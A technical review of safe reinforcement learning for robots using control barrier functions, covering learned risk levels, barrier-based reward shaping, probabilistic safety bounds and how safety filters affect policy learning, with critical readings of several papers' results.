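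The 5.0 points are also in doubt because Wang and colleagues give the fixed setting as β = 0.5, which is ambiguous. The comparison is fair if 0.5 is the total for the three obstacles. But if each obstacle gets 0.5, the total is 1.5, and the version with learned risk levels may have done better simply because its constraints were stricter.

The filter's effect on travel time is also unclear. In the main comparison, DiffCVaR takes 6.86 seconds on a successful trip and has an average return of 2.38. In the ablation, what should be the same policy, with an identical success rate, takes 14.42 seconds and has an average return of 3.21. The graph-network policy without a filter takes 6.36 seconds in the ablation. Depending on which table is right, the filter either adds about half a second or more than doubles the travel time. Wang and colleagues call the method efficient and do not explain the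 discrepancy.

### Buying speed with risk

One objection to letting a policy set its own risk level is that the policy maximises reward, and taking more risk can increase reward. In the crowd test, the robot gets +20 for reaching the goal and −20 for a collision. If the discount factor is 0.99 per step and we ignore the smaller reward terms, arriving one second earlier raises the discounted value of the goal by about 10%. The policy would therefore gain by accepting up to 4.8 percentage points of extra collision probability to arrive a second earlier. A learner free to choose any β would raise it whenever the benefit of arriving earlier outweighed the expected collision penalty.

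DiffCVaR guards against a badly trained policy by fixing the sum of the risk levels at 0.5. The policy cannot raise this sum or shrink an obstacle, so the limit on risk does not depend on what the policy has learned. It also cannot evade the limit by dividing the total unevenly. For Gaussian modes, any split among three obstacles allows a combined probability of about 20–21% per step of breaking the barrier condition.

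That limit is generous, so the guarantee for a whole trip is weak. The budget also resets at every step, so a policy that uses all of it now has the full amount again 0.1 seconds later. It covers only the three nearest of the 20 obstacles, and the slack lets the robot exceed it when the constraints conflict. A budget for the whole trip would force the policy to save risk for the moments that need it, but the filter would have to track how much the robot had already used.

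In the experiments, the policy did not trade safety for speed when it could set both parameters itself. In the ablation, the full method collided in 2.6% of episodes, compared with 14.4% for the version with both parameters fixed, and its successful trips took 1.6 seconds longer. This is reassuring when the reward penalizes collisions heavily, but it is little evidence of how the policy would behave if the reward favored fast deliveries.

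### Screening barrier parameters instead of training a policy

Another approach uses a learned model only to evaluate proposals. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) adapts the decay rate α and uses the risk signal to reject unsafe values. Its method, Online Adaptive CBF, leaves the nominal action to an ordinary controller. For robots that control acceleration rather than speed, the barrier has two decay rates, and the method adjusts both.

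At each update, the method samples candidate values near the current ones. It discards any for which the present state already lies outside the corresponding safe set. Three neural networks, trained in advance on simulated runs, then predict two numbers for every remaining candidate: a risk score, and how long the robot would spend making slow progress towards its goal. Each prediction is a Gaussian distribution. A candidate has to pass two tests:

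- The epistemic gate rejects it if the three networks disagree too much, which suggests that the training data did not cover the situation.
- The CVaR test averages the worst 5% of risk scores under each network and rejects the candidate if the highest of the three averages exceeds a limit.

The method applies the remaining candidate with the least predicted slow time. The CVaR test limits the risk score, which is always at least λ₁exp(−λ₂b), where b is the smallest value of the barrier constraint over the predicted run and λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants. A score of λ₁ or less is therefore possible only if b is non-negative, meaning that the robot never breaks the constraint during that run. Unlike CAPSULE's margin, which ignores disagreement between networks, this procedure checks for missing data before it accounts for noise.

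Kim and colleagues set the threshold of the epistemic gate with conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates a threshold on held-out data. They use 200,000 simulated trajectories to choose a threshold that a new trajectory of the same kind will stay below with a probability of about 95%. This limits how often the gate rejects a familiar situation, but not how often it accepts an unfamiliar one, which is the more dangerous mistake. Choosing the fastest remaining candidate makes such mistakes matter more, because the candidates whose risk the networks underestimate will often be the fast ones. The printed algorithm also has no rule for when every candidate fails.

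Kim and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with 100 trials per robot. A trial fails if the robot collides or the program becomes infeasible. The times are averaged over successful trials only. The table shows results for a robot with limited acceleration among obstacles and a car-like model among moving obstacles.

| Method | Limited acceleration: failures | Time | Car-like model: failures | Time |
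|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed low α | 0% | 31.1 s | 0% | 19.9 s |
| Fixed high α | 39% | 10.3 s | 84% | 4.2 s |
| BarrierNet | 60% | 8.1 s | 75% | 4.0 s |
| Online Adaptive CBF | 0% | 10.8 s | 1% | 9.8 s |

The first robot travelled almost as fast as with a high α and did not fail in 100 trials, although this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%. The method also adapts α for a simulated aircraft that switches from cruising to hovering. The aircraft approaches at 20 m/s, and the method keeps α low so that it brakes early. As the aircraft slows down, α rises, and the aircraft passes below an obstacle instead of climbing over it. It lands after about 10 seconds, whereas it takes 13.5 seconds with a fixed low α and crashes with a fixed high α.

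None of these comparisons removes the epistemic gate or the CVaR test, so they show the value of adapting α but not of either check. They also show that failures on the first robot rise from 0% to 11% when the network that represents the surroundings is replaced with an encoder that uses only the closest obstacles. As in the crowd test, the quality of the obstacle representation had a large effect of its own.

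BarrierNet reached the goal in 83.2% of episodes in the crowd test but in only 40% of trials with limited acceleration. The likely reason is that the robot in the crowd test can change its speed instantly, while the one that Kim and colleagues simulated can brake at no more than 0.5 m/s². BarrierNet checks the constraint only at the present instant, so it may not respond to an obstacle until the robot can no longer stop. DiffCVaR may have the same problem, because it also checks only the present instant. Wang and colleagues tested it only on the robot that can stop at once. A learned margin might make up for slow brakes, but nobody has shown that it does. Kim and Panagou also co-wrote the DiffCVaR paper, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

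### Switching filters when safety deteriorates

The level of caution can also depend on context without being learned. In *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025) give a simulated car two filters. The first, an ordinary barrier filter with slack, treats noisy measurements of pedestrians as exact. The second is a CVaR filter for the worst 5% of cases. The car switches from the first to the second when a monitor finds that too many recent steps have gone badly.

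A step counts as bad if H is below 1, so the monitor reacts before the car breaks the barrier condition. The budget is one bad step in any five. In one version, the monitor switches filters as soon as the budget runs out. In the other, it also waits until the solver reports that the first filter's program is infeasible.

Chang and colleagues prove that four good steps make up for one bad step with H as low as −3.8, so a car that is safe at the start of a five-step window is also safe at the end. The proof assumes that the budget holds. Switching filters does not ensure this, because the CVaR filter only requires the tail average of H to be at least zero, or less with slack, and a step with H = 0 still counts as bad.

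In the hardest test, with three pedestrians and errors of up to 5 m in each coordinate of their positions, Chang and colleagues ran 300 trials:

| Filter | Trials without a collision | Average closest distance | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier with slack | 67% | 6.3 m | 22 ms |
| CVaR at all times | 98% | 11.3 m | 56 ms |
| CVaR with an adaptive level | 84% | 7.3 m | 77 ms |
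| Switching, infeasibility required | 94% | 7.1 m | 24 ms |
| Switching on bad steps alone | 96% | 8.3 m | 26 ms |

Across the tested scenarios, the CVaR filter was active in fewer than 3% of steps, which supports the view that a robot needs strict caution only occasionally. The method also uses a monitor that an engineer can read in full.

The comparison in the third row, which appears to count against adaptive risk levels, may not be fair. Chang and colleagues define the level as a confidence level, so the fixed setting of 0.95 averages the worst 5% of cases. The adaptive filter chooses from levels between 0.01 and 0.50. If these are also confidence levels, its most cautious option averages the worst half of cases, so it could not be as cautious as the filter in the second row.

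### RADAR-BPO's risk signal

Despite its name, "risk-aware, dynamic, adaptive regulation barrier policy optimization" (RADAR-BPO) does not let the agent control its own caution. The method, from Guo, Wang and colleagues' *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Safety Filter for Collision Risk Mitigation* (2025), combines a policy trained by PPO with a barrier filter whose α stays at 1.0 throughout. The policy outputs a speed and a turning rate but no risk level or margin, and Guo and colleagues leave adaptive barrier parameters to future work.

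The only risk signal is a reward term that takes one value when the nearest obstacle is closer than 0.5 m and another otherwise. It does not include a probability, a distribution of outcomes or a measure of how bad a collision would be. The barrier h is the squared distance to the nearest obstacle minus 0.5², so the term amounts to a penalty for h < 0.

Guo and colleagues report that their method collided less often than PPO alone in all three of their simulated environments. The collision rate fell from 30.7% to 10.7% with pedestrians and fixed obstacles together, and from 33% to 18% with fixed obstacles alone. The 18% rate is surprising because stopping always satisfies the constraint when nothing else moves, so a filter that met the usual conditions would have prevented all of those collisions. The filter also computes dh/dt as though pedestrians stood still and does not let the robot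 reverse, so it can stop the robot in a pedestrian's path but cannot back it out of the way.

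## Using the barrier as the risk signal in the reward

The risk term in RADAR-BPO's reward changes only when the robot comes within half a metre of an obstacle, but a barrier filter computes more informative numbers at every step. The value of h measures the distance to danger, dh/dt + αh measures how close the proposed action is to breaking the barrier condition, and the size of the correction measures how far the proposed action was from a permitted one. A designer can put any of these in the reward without a probability model. The aim is to train a policy that proposes safe actions itself, so that the filter rarely has to act or the designer can remove it after training.

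A filter alone does not teach a policy to propose safe actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained behind a filter may come to rely on it. If the filter lets a robot move towards a wall at −2 m/s but no faster, a robot that always proposes −3 m/s follows the same path as one that proposes −2 m/s. Without an extra reward term, both proposals therefore earn the same reward.

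### Four reward terms and a wall

Yang and colleagues sort earlier reward terms into fixed penalties, penalties proportional to the correction, and terms built from the barrier condition. The last kind has two versions, one of which also rewards the agent for satisfying the condition by a margin. The table shows each term with a weight of 1 for the robot 2 m from the wall, where α = 1 per second limits its velocity to −2 m/s.

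| Reward term | Proposes −3 m/s | Proposes −2.1 m/s | Proposes −0.8 m/s | Stands still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty for an unsafe proposal | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus the size of the correction | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| min(dh/dt + αh, 0) | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| dh/dt + αh | −1 | −0.1 | +1.2 | +2 |

All four penalise the dangerous proposal immediately, whereas a collision penalty would arrive 0.67 seconds later. The fixed penalty is the same for a slight excess as for a large one, so the policy gets no credit for slowing from 3 to 2.1 m/s. The second and third rows match only because h is the distance itself here. If h were ten times the distance, the filter's behaviour and its 1 m/s correction would not change, but the penalty in the third row would be ten times larger.

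The term in the last row also rewards the robot for staying away from the wall, and retreating at 3 m/s would earn +5. This bonus discourages the robot from approaching a goal near the wall.

Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) used this last form in *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* to keep the joint angles of simulated walking robots within their limits. For a joint with limits of −1 and 1, their quadratic barrier is 1 − s², where s is the angle. Their exponential barrier is nearly flat inside the limits and falls steeply outside. They report that training converged 1.4 to 2.8 times faster than with the ordinary reward, and that the robots needed as little as 50–60% of the actuation effort. On a real four-legged robot, the ordinary policy fell, while the policy with the barrier term followed commands without falling after half as much training.

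These results concern speed and energy. Nilaksh and colleagues note that the method does not guarantee safety during or after training, though elsewhere in the paper they claim that it "inherently satisfies constraints". Their barrier also sums the terms for all joints, so it can be positive while one joint is outside its limits. For example, with one joint at 0 and another at 1.3, the quadratic sum is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31.

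The dh/dt part of their reward has less influence than it seems to. Without discounting, increases and decreases in h cancel, so the sum of this part over an episode depends only on the first and last values of h. That leaves αh, a bonus for being in states with a high h. Cutting off the positive values, as in the third row, prevents this cancellation, because a slow retreat can no longer make up for a fast approach.

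### CBF-RL

Yang and colleagues use the filter and a barrier reward together during training. The filter is the closed-form correction described earlier. With a for the gradient of h and b for −αh, it replaces any proposal for which a·u_nom < b with

u = u_nom + (b − a·u_nom) · a / ‖a‖²

The reward term that they add to the task reward is

w · [ max(a·u_nom − b, 0) + exp(−‖u_nom − u‖²/σ²) − 1 ]

In their navigation task, w = 100 and σ = 0.5. The exponential part, which penalises corrections, is −0.04 for a correction of 0.1 m/s and −0.98 for one of 1 m/s, and it never falls below −1.

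The first part has a sign problem. Yang and colleagues describe the term as a penalty, but the printed maximum is zero for unsafe proposals and positive for safe ones, because a·u_nom − b equals dh/dt + αh. With this formula, a robot standing 2 m from the nearest obstacle with α = 1 would receive 200 per step, while the reward for moving towards the goal is at most 20 per step. A policy trained on this would probably wait in the most open spot. Their policies do reach the goal, so the code probably uses a minimum instead. The formula for the humanoid's obstacle avoidance has a second reversed sign, which would reward walking towards the obstacle.

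The navigation task places a simulated robot, obstacles and a goal at random in a walled square. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which each policy succeeded.

| Trained with | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Barrier reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

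When the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy with no safety training. It had learned to reach goals while the filter steered it around the obstacles.

The barrier reward prevents most of this loss, and works almost as well without the training filter. The gap between 92.7% and 91.9% is smaller than its standard error of 1.2 points, so the training filter did not measurably improve the final policy's safety in this test. The reward also made no measurable difference to safety when the filter was on at deployment.

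The training filter did help when Yang and colleagues added random noise of 20% of the robot's top speed to its velocity. When tested without a filter, the policy trained with both the filter and the barrier reward succeeded in 91.7% of environments and the reward-only policy in 87.6%, a gap of about three standard errors. The filter also prevented violations during training, and both variants that used it learned faster. The table has one success rate per variant and no spread across training runs, so repeating the training might change the smaller gaps.

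The hardware tests used a Unitree G1 humanoid robot without a filter. Training simulated the robot's full dynamics, and only the barrier and the filter used a simplified model of its motion. For obstacles, h was the clearance between the robot and the nearest cylinder. For stairs, it was the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the next riser, the vertical face of a step. The robot steered around obstacles even when the operator commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed wooden stairs with 14 cm risers and two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors. It also climbed 30 cm risers, where it caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier.

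Yang and colleagues give no success counts for these tests and did not try the reward-only policy on the robot. For the stairs, they also changed the reward for lifting the feet and penalised forces on the swinging foot, but they do not say whether the policy that stumbled had these changes.

### Guided by Guardrails

Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, found that a barrier reward on its own taught the robot nothing. Their simulated robot moves at 0.2 m/s in an arena 1.5 m square with one obstacle, and the policy controls only its turning rate. It earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 10 at a time for colliding. A collision does not end the episode, so the losses continue for as long as the robot stays in the obstacle. Guerrier and colleagues chose this to represent lasting damage. They compared ordinary training with three uses of the barrier, over ten random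 seeds:

- The filter variant overrides the policy when the robot is within a safe distance of the obstacle.
- The reward variant never overrides the policy. It is meant to penalise any difference from the filter's action within the same distance.
- The decay variant executes a weighted average of the filter's action and the policy's. The filter's weight falls to zero over training.

Ordinary training did not produce a policy that reliably reached the goal or avoided the obstacle, and the reward variant did no better. The filter variant reached the goal, but it drove through the obstacle once the filter was off, and its critic assigned high values to positions inside the obstacle. This agrees with the 38.7% in the navigation test. Only the decay variant learned both skills and kept them without the filter. It first learned to reach the goal, then to avoid the obstacle as its own actions gained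 weight, and it also learned to leave the obstacle after driving into it. Ten runs of one of the trained policies on a real four-wheeled robot closely matched the simulated runs.

The failure of the reward variant is weak evidence against barrier rewards, because the task and the penalty both made learning unusually hard. Yang and colleagues' policy reached the goal in 51.4% of tests even without safety training, helped by a reward for every bit of progress. The robot in the arena gets no reward until it reaches the goal. Driving straight through the obstacle takes about 40 steps and incurs a penalty of about 400, while reaching the goal earns 10. A robot that hasn't yet found the goal therefore does best by keeping away from that part of the arena, and a safety penalty cannot help it find the goal.

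The penalty also comes too late. At its maximum turning rate, the robot turns in a circle of radius 0.29 m. If it is heading straight for the obstacle, it has to start turning when the two centres are about 0.62 m apart to avoid contact, which occurs at 0.40 m, but the safe distance is only 0.45 m. The filter can still slow the robot down when it is too close to turn away, whereas the reward variant keeps its speed fixed and then penalises the policy for not slowing down. Finally, the printed reward has a positive sign, so it rewards the robot for differing from the safe action. If the code has the same sign, the experiment did not test a penalty.

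The decay variant gradually gives up the safety guarantee. If the agent proposes −3 m/s at the wall, the safe action is −2 m/s and the two are weighted equally, the robot executes −2.5 m/s and violates the barrier condition. Late in training, the agent therefore learns partly from real collisions, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on an expensive robot.

### When a barrier value bounds a probability

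Designers choose the weights of these penalties largely by trial and error, because there is no natural way to convert a violation of 1 m/s into task reward. A probability of failure is easier to convert, because if a crash reduces the reward by 100, a 1% chance of a crash reduces the expected reward by 1. The safety critics described earlier estimate this probability from experience, while another kind of barrier can give an upper bound on it.

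Let B be a function of the state that is never negative. It is at most η at the start and at least ν in every unsafe state, with η below ν, so unlike h it is high where there is danger. Suppose also that B rises by at most c per step on average, whatever the present state. Then

P(reaching an unsafe state within T steps) ≤ (η + cT) / ν

The bound holds because, if we stop the process as soon as it reaches an unsafe state, the average of B is at most η + cT. If the process reaches an unsafe state with probability p, those cases alone contribute at least pν to the average, so p is at most (η + cT)/ν. When c = 0, the bound is η/ν for any number of steps.

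The distance to a wall does not by itself bound the probability of hitting it. Suppose a robot starts 8 m from a wall and at each step moves 1 m towards or away from it at random, until it hits the wall or gets 10 m away. Let B = 1 − h/10, where h is the distance to the wall in metres, so B is 0.2 at the start and 1 at the wall. If both directions are equally likely, B stays the same on average and the probability of a collision is exactly 0.2. If the robot moves towards the wall 60% of the time, the probability from the same starting distance is 0.57. B then rises by 0.02 per step on average, so the bound on the probability of a collision is 0.4 for the first 10 steps and reaches 1 at 40 steps, where it is uninformative.

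B is hard to find when the dynamics are unknown. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) learns it while the agent trains. The method labels recorded states as safe or unsafe and fits B to the labels as a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps centred on those states. It estimates the average next value of B from a weighted combination of what followed similar states and actions in the data, then adds an allowance for estimation error. It uses B to correct actions and does not put it in the reward. The printed algorithm corrects an action only if the robot is already in an unsafe state, so it helps the robot recover but doesn't prevent the first violation.

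Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks against four methods for constrained decision processes. On the five harder tasks, the trained policies incurred no safety cost and achieved returns at least as high as the best baseline's. On a four-legged robot, the method's return was 5,820, while the best baseline had a return of 1,404 and an average cost of 50. On a task where a car climbs a hill, the method had the highest cost of the five methods. Violations during training ranged from 24 to 105,113. Every average cost and episode length in the results is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each policy was tested on five episodes. Five episodes without a safety cost are compatible with a failure probability of up to 45%.

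The method's main attraction is that it also gives a guaranteed probability of safety, with reported values from 0.572 for the car to 0.972 for a balancing task. These values are hard to reconcile with the theorem. In the state where B is lowest, B cannot fall further on average, so c must be at least as large as the error allowance. With the 2,000 samples used in the harder tasks, the allowance is at least 9% of ν per step. The bound on the failure probability over a 1,000-step episode would then be above 90, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. A million samples would only reduce it to about 4.

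An error in the formula for c may explain the discrepancy. The formula takes the minimum over all states, but the theorem requires the maximum because the limit on the rise must hold in every state. The theorem also only requires each state to have an action that keeps the rise below c, and the learned policy may choose a different action. The underlying inequality is sound, but these experiments do not show that the method can produce a useful bound for tasks this long.

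### Trading safety for reward, and losing the filter

A policy trained only with a penalty will break the barrier condition whenever doing so adds more task reward than the penalty removes. Suppose each extra metre per second towards the goal adds 1 to the reward, and the penalty is the exponential part of the CBF-RL reward with a weight of 2. Exceeding the barrier's speed limit by 1 m/s adds 1 and brings a penalty of 1.96, but exceeding it by 3 m/s adds 3 and brings a penalty of only 2. The policy will therefore avoid small violations and commit large ones. A penalty proportional to the correction avoids this flaw, since a weight of 2 makes the penalty twice the gain at any excess speed, but the weight must still exceed the most task reward the policy can gain per unit of correction.

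Keeping the filter on during training removes the incentive to propose unsafe actions, because the robot executes only permitted ones. An unsafe proposal receives the same reward as the permitted action that replaces it, minus the penalty. In principle, any positive penalty weight is then enough, as long as the policy can observe what the filter uses. This is a better argument for combining the filter and the penalty than the ablation. It does not apply to terms that also reward a high h, because these still draw the robot away from its goal.

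The argument applies to the optimal policy, which a neural network only approximates. In the navigation test, switching off the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, even for the policy trained with both parts. No reward term can replace the filter's guarantee at each step, so an engineer who can run the filter at deployment should keep it. Yang and colleagues give limited computing power on humanoids as one reason to drop it, but their closed-form correction takes only a few arithmetic operations per step.

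The stair task is a better case for omitting the filter. The humanoid senses only its own joints and movements, so it cannot compute the distance from its foot to the next riser. The simulator provides that distance exactly, so the reward can include the barrier during training even though no filter could run on the robot. The only evidence that the resulting policy is safe then comes from trials.

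## Learning stability when a filter changes the agent's actions

When the robot proposes −3 m/s and the filter executes −2 m/s, there are two actions, but the learning algorithm's theory assumes one. Researchers disagree about how much this harms training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) argues that treating the filter as an unknown part of the environment can make learning difficult, because the filter's output changes sharply near danger. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can treat the filter this way and still arrive at the best safe policy. Both can be right, because the objection concerns how quickly and reliably training converges, and the proof concerns the policy it converges to.

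### Many proposals, one executed action

A filter can turn many proposed actions into the same executed action, as it does at the wall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. A perfect critic that takes the proposed (nominal) action as input gives all these proposals the same value, so its slope there is zero and it gives the policy no direction in which to improve.

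This does no harm if −2 m/s is the best action. But if the goal is close and −1 m/s would be best, a policy that proposes −3 m/s gets no gradient towards −1 m/s, because the critic is flat there. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. After 50 updates, the policy's proposals were still unsafe, and the filter did not correct them to the best action.

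If the robot can also move sideways, the critic can still compare sideways velocities, because the filter changes only the velocity towards the wall. In a corner, two active constraints can prevent the critic from comparing velocities in either direction.

In practice the critic is rarely perfect. A neural network tends to smooth the kink at −2 m/s, which leaves some slope on the unsafe side, and Markgraf and colleagues note that this may help learning. Random exploration also helps, but less as the policy moves further into the unsafe region. If proposals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, about one in 44 is permitted when the mean is −3 m/s, and about one in 30,000 when it is −4 m/s. The penalty on corrections from the previous section restores the slope directly, because the reward then falls as the correction grows.

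### Which action belongs in the update

Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Each update multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the action's log-probability. For this to work, the action must be the nominal action, the one the policy sampled.

Suppose the mean proposal is −3 m/s, the standard deviation is 0.5 m/s, and the reward is 1 whatever the robot does. The correct average gradient with respect to the mean is zero, because proposals above and below the mean cancel out. If the program records executed actions instead of proposals, nearly all of them are −2 m/s, which is above the mean. The average gradient is then about 4, so the policy shifts towards slower proposals even though they earn no more reward. If the reward were −1, the policy would shift towards faster ones.

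Subtracting a baseline from the reward removes this error, but not the bias in general. Suppose the mean is −2 m/s and the reward equals the executed speed towards the wall. The correct gradient is −0.5, because changing the mean changes the executed speed only for the slower half of the proposals. Computing the gradient from executed actions with an exact baseline gives −0.34.

According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from the current policy's behaviour, must store the nominal action with the reward and next state that the executed action produced. Markgraf and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the resulting gradient is unbiased.

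An off-policy algorithm learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that may come from older policies. The buffer can record either the action the policy proposed or the action executed after filtering. Records of the executed action correctly describe how the environment responds, whatever the filter did. But the critic is then never trained on unsafe actions, so its values for them are unreliable. The policy update therefore has to pass each proposed action through the filter before the critic evaluates it, which requires differentiating through the filter.

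### The gradient through an active filter

For a single active constraint a·u ≥ b, the closed-form filter from the previous section has the derivative

∂u/∂u_nom = I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This matrix removes the component along a and keeps the rest. For the robot on a line there is no rest, and the derivative is zero.

The picture changes if the policy also outputs the risk level. With a CVaR constraint and Gaussian noise, the executed action while the filter is active is

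u = −αh + κ(β)σ

The nominal action does not appear in this formula, but β does. Differentiating, with z = Φ⁻¹(β) as before, gives

∂u/∂β = −σ(z + κ(β))/β

This is negative, so a higher β permits a faster approach. The table shows its size for a robot 2 m from the obstacle, with α = 1 per second, σ = 0.5 m/s and a proposed velocity of −3 m/s.

| β | Executed velocity | Extra speed from raising β by 0.001 |
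|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.60 m/s | 0.8 mm/s |
| 0.1 | −1.12 m/s | 2.4 mm/s |
| 0.01 | −0.67 m/s | 17 mm/s |

A learnable risk level β therefore still receives a gradient when the nominal action receives none. If the critic's value rises as the robot slows down, the update lowers β. When the nominal action already meets the constraint, it receives the whole gradient and β receives none.

The signal is about 20 times stronger at β = 0.01 than at β = 0.5, so a learning rate that suits one end of the range may be far too high or too low at the other. If the network outputs log β instead, the difference shrinks to a factor of about 2.4.

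The signal can also change what β means. If the best velocity is −1 m/s and the proposal is stuck at −3 m/s, the policy can obtain −1 m/s by setting β to about 0.06. It has then learned to use the risk level to control speed, and an engineer would be wrong to read 0.06 as an estimate of danger.

### Learning the correction, or differentiating through it

In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) objected that the usual algorithm updates the policy around the policy's proposed action instead of the action the robot took. If the proposed action would drive a car into an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the next update should start from the action the filter substituted.

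Their method, RL-CBF, adds all past corrections to the policy. At the wall, the policy proposes −3 m/s and the filter adds 1 m/s. In the next round the stored correction supplies the 1 m/s, so the search starts from −2 m/s and the filter has little left to correct. The filter now permits half of the random proposals, instead of one in 44. Storing every past policy and filter would take a lot of memory, so a neural network learns the sum of the corrections. The third network in CAPSULE has the same role. This approximation does not weaken the safety guarantee, because the filter still acts last, but Cheng and colleagues' bound on how much performance can drop in one update may no longer hold.

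The filter uses the discrete barrier condition and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the unknown part of the dynamics and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Cheng and colleagues tighten the constraint by a multiple of that uncertainty, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

RL-CBF was combined with DDPG and with TRPO, an on-policy algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. On an inverted pendulum, both combinations stayed within the permitted angle throughout training, even though the initial model's mass and length were off by 40%. Both came close to the best solution quickly, while TRPO and DDPG without the filter did so more slowly and less reliably. In the other task, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line. With the filter, both algorithms kept the car at least the required 2 m from the others, whereas almost all trials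 without it had collisions, even late in training. TRPO learned faster with the filter, but DDPG did not find a good policy with or without it.

These learning curves compare RL-CBF with training without a filter. They show that a filter and a learned model together can speed up training, but not that the mismatch between the agent's chosen actions and the filtered ones had slowed it. Testing that would require a run with the filter but without the learned correction.

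Emam and colleagues came closer to such a test. They objected to the learned correction because it is only an approximation. Cheng and colleagues' barriers also had to be linear in the state, which limits obstacles to shapes with flat sides. Emam and colleagues use a robust barrier, whose constraint must hold for every disturbance in a set estimated by a Gaussian process. They train the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that rewards the policy for staying random. The critic takes the executed action as input, and the policy's gradient passes through the quadratic program.

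They compared differentiating through the filter with training the same learner behind an ordinary filter, and with a version that learned the corrections as Cheng and colleagues had. Each method ran with ten random seeds, and no run had a safety violation. On a wheeled robot avoiding round obstacles, all methods converged to a good policy, and differentiating through the filter helped only slightly. On a version of the five-car task, it clearly sped up learning, and the learner behind an ordinary filter without learned corrections failed to find a useful policy in several runs.

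Emam and colleagues attribute the difference to how abruptly the filter brakes or accelerates the car. This fits the results, but the gradient through the filter can hardly explain the gain, because the car's action is a single acceleration, which an active constraint fixes almost completely, as at the wall. The gain more likely came from training the critic on executed actions. The car's next speed depends smoothly on the executed acceleration, but its dependence on the proposed acceleration has a kink wherever the filter becomes active.

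### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compared the two arrangements more systematically. The filter can be part of the environment, with the critic evaluating proposed actions, or part of the policy, with the critic evaluating executed actions. They prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. For on-policy algorithms that learn only state values, such as A2C, every update is also identical. Their analysis leaves out PPO and SAC because these modify the basic gradient.

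The experiments used A2C and TD3, a successor to DDPG, on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and the energy management of a building, with seven training runs per setting. The filters kept the system inside precomputed safe sets or away from obstacles. They did not use a barrier function, but the projection works the same way.

A2C performed equally well in both arrangements, as the theory predicts. TD3 did clearly better with the filter in the environment on every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. With the filter in the policy, its training returns varied widely because several runs never converged. TD3 did worse in this arrangement because the zero derivative affects every update at an active constraint, whereas the flat critic is a serious problem only if the critic is accurate.

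Adding a loss on the size of the correction fixed most of the failures. Markgraf and colleagues also tried a separate critic that predicts future corrections. The critic worked better where the best action was well inside the safe set, because it can move a proposed action past the boundary, while the simple loss stops at the boundary. With one of these additions, putting the filter in the policy worked as well as or better than putting it in the environment with a reward penalty. However, the main comparison shows only the best of four penalty weights for each method, and differentiating through the filter took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

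These results seem to contradict those of Emam and colleagues, who found that moving the filter into the policy helped. The difference probably comes from the learning algorithm, though neither paper tests this. TD3 evaluates one proposed action per state when it updates the policy, and if the filter corrects that action, the gradient along the constraint is lost. SAC evaluates randomly sampled actions, and those that need no correction still provide a gradient.

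### The optimality theorem

Oh and colleagues start from a decision process in which the probability of failure must be exactly zero. Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every possible next state lies in Ω*. A perfect filter φ has two properties for every state s in Ω*:

- φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal a.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

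The filtered decision process has the same states and rewards, but its response to a proposal a is the world's response to φ(s, a). The learner does not know that the filter exists. If training starts inside Ω*, rewards are bounded, and neither the world nor the filter changes over time, the theorem has three parts:

1. The agent never leaves Ω* during training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
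2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges on the filtered one, provided that its usual conditions on exploration and step sizes still hold.
3. If a policy's return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible, then the same policy run through the same filter is within ε of the best safe policy.

The last part follows from the definition of optimal value. A state's optimal value is the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value over all available actions. In the filtered process, the learner can choose any proposal, and the filter maps the proposals onto exactly the set of safe actions. Choosing the best proposal therefore gives the same result as choosing the best safe action, so the filtered process has the same optimal values as the process restricted to safe actions. Action aliasing does not affect this result,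 because duplicating an action does not change which action is best.

The filter has to be very permissive to count as perfect. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, the robot 2 m from the wall could safely move at up to 20 m/s, because it can stop instantly before the next step, but a barrier with α = 1 per second blocks any speed above 2 m/s. Only α = 10 per second, which makes αΔt equal to 1, gives this robot a perfect filter. With a smaller α, the same argument shows that the learner can reach the best policy the filter permits, but that policy may be worse than the best safe one.

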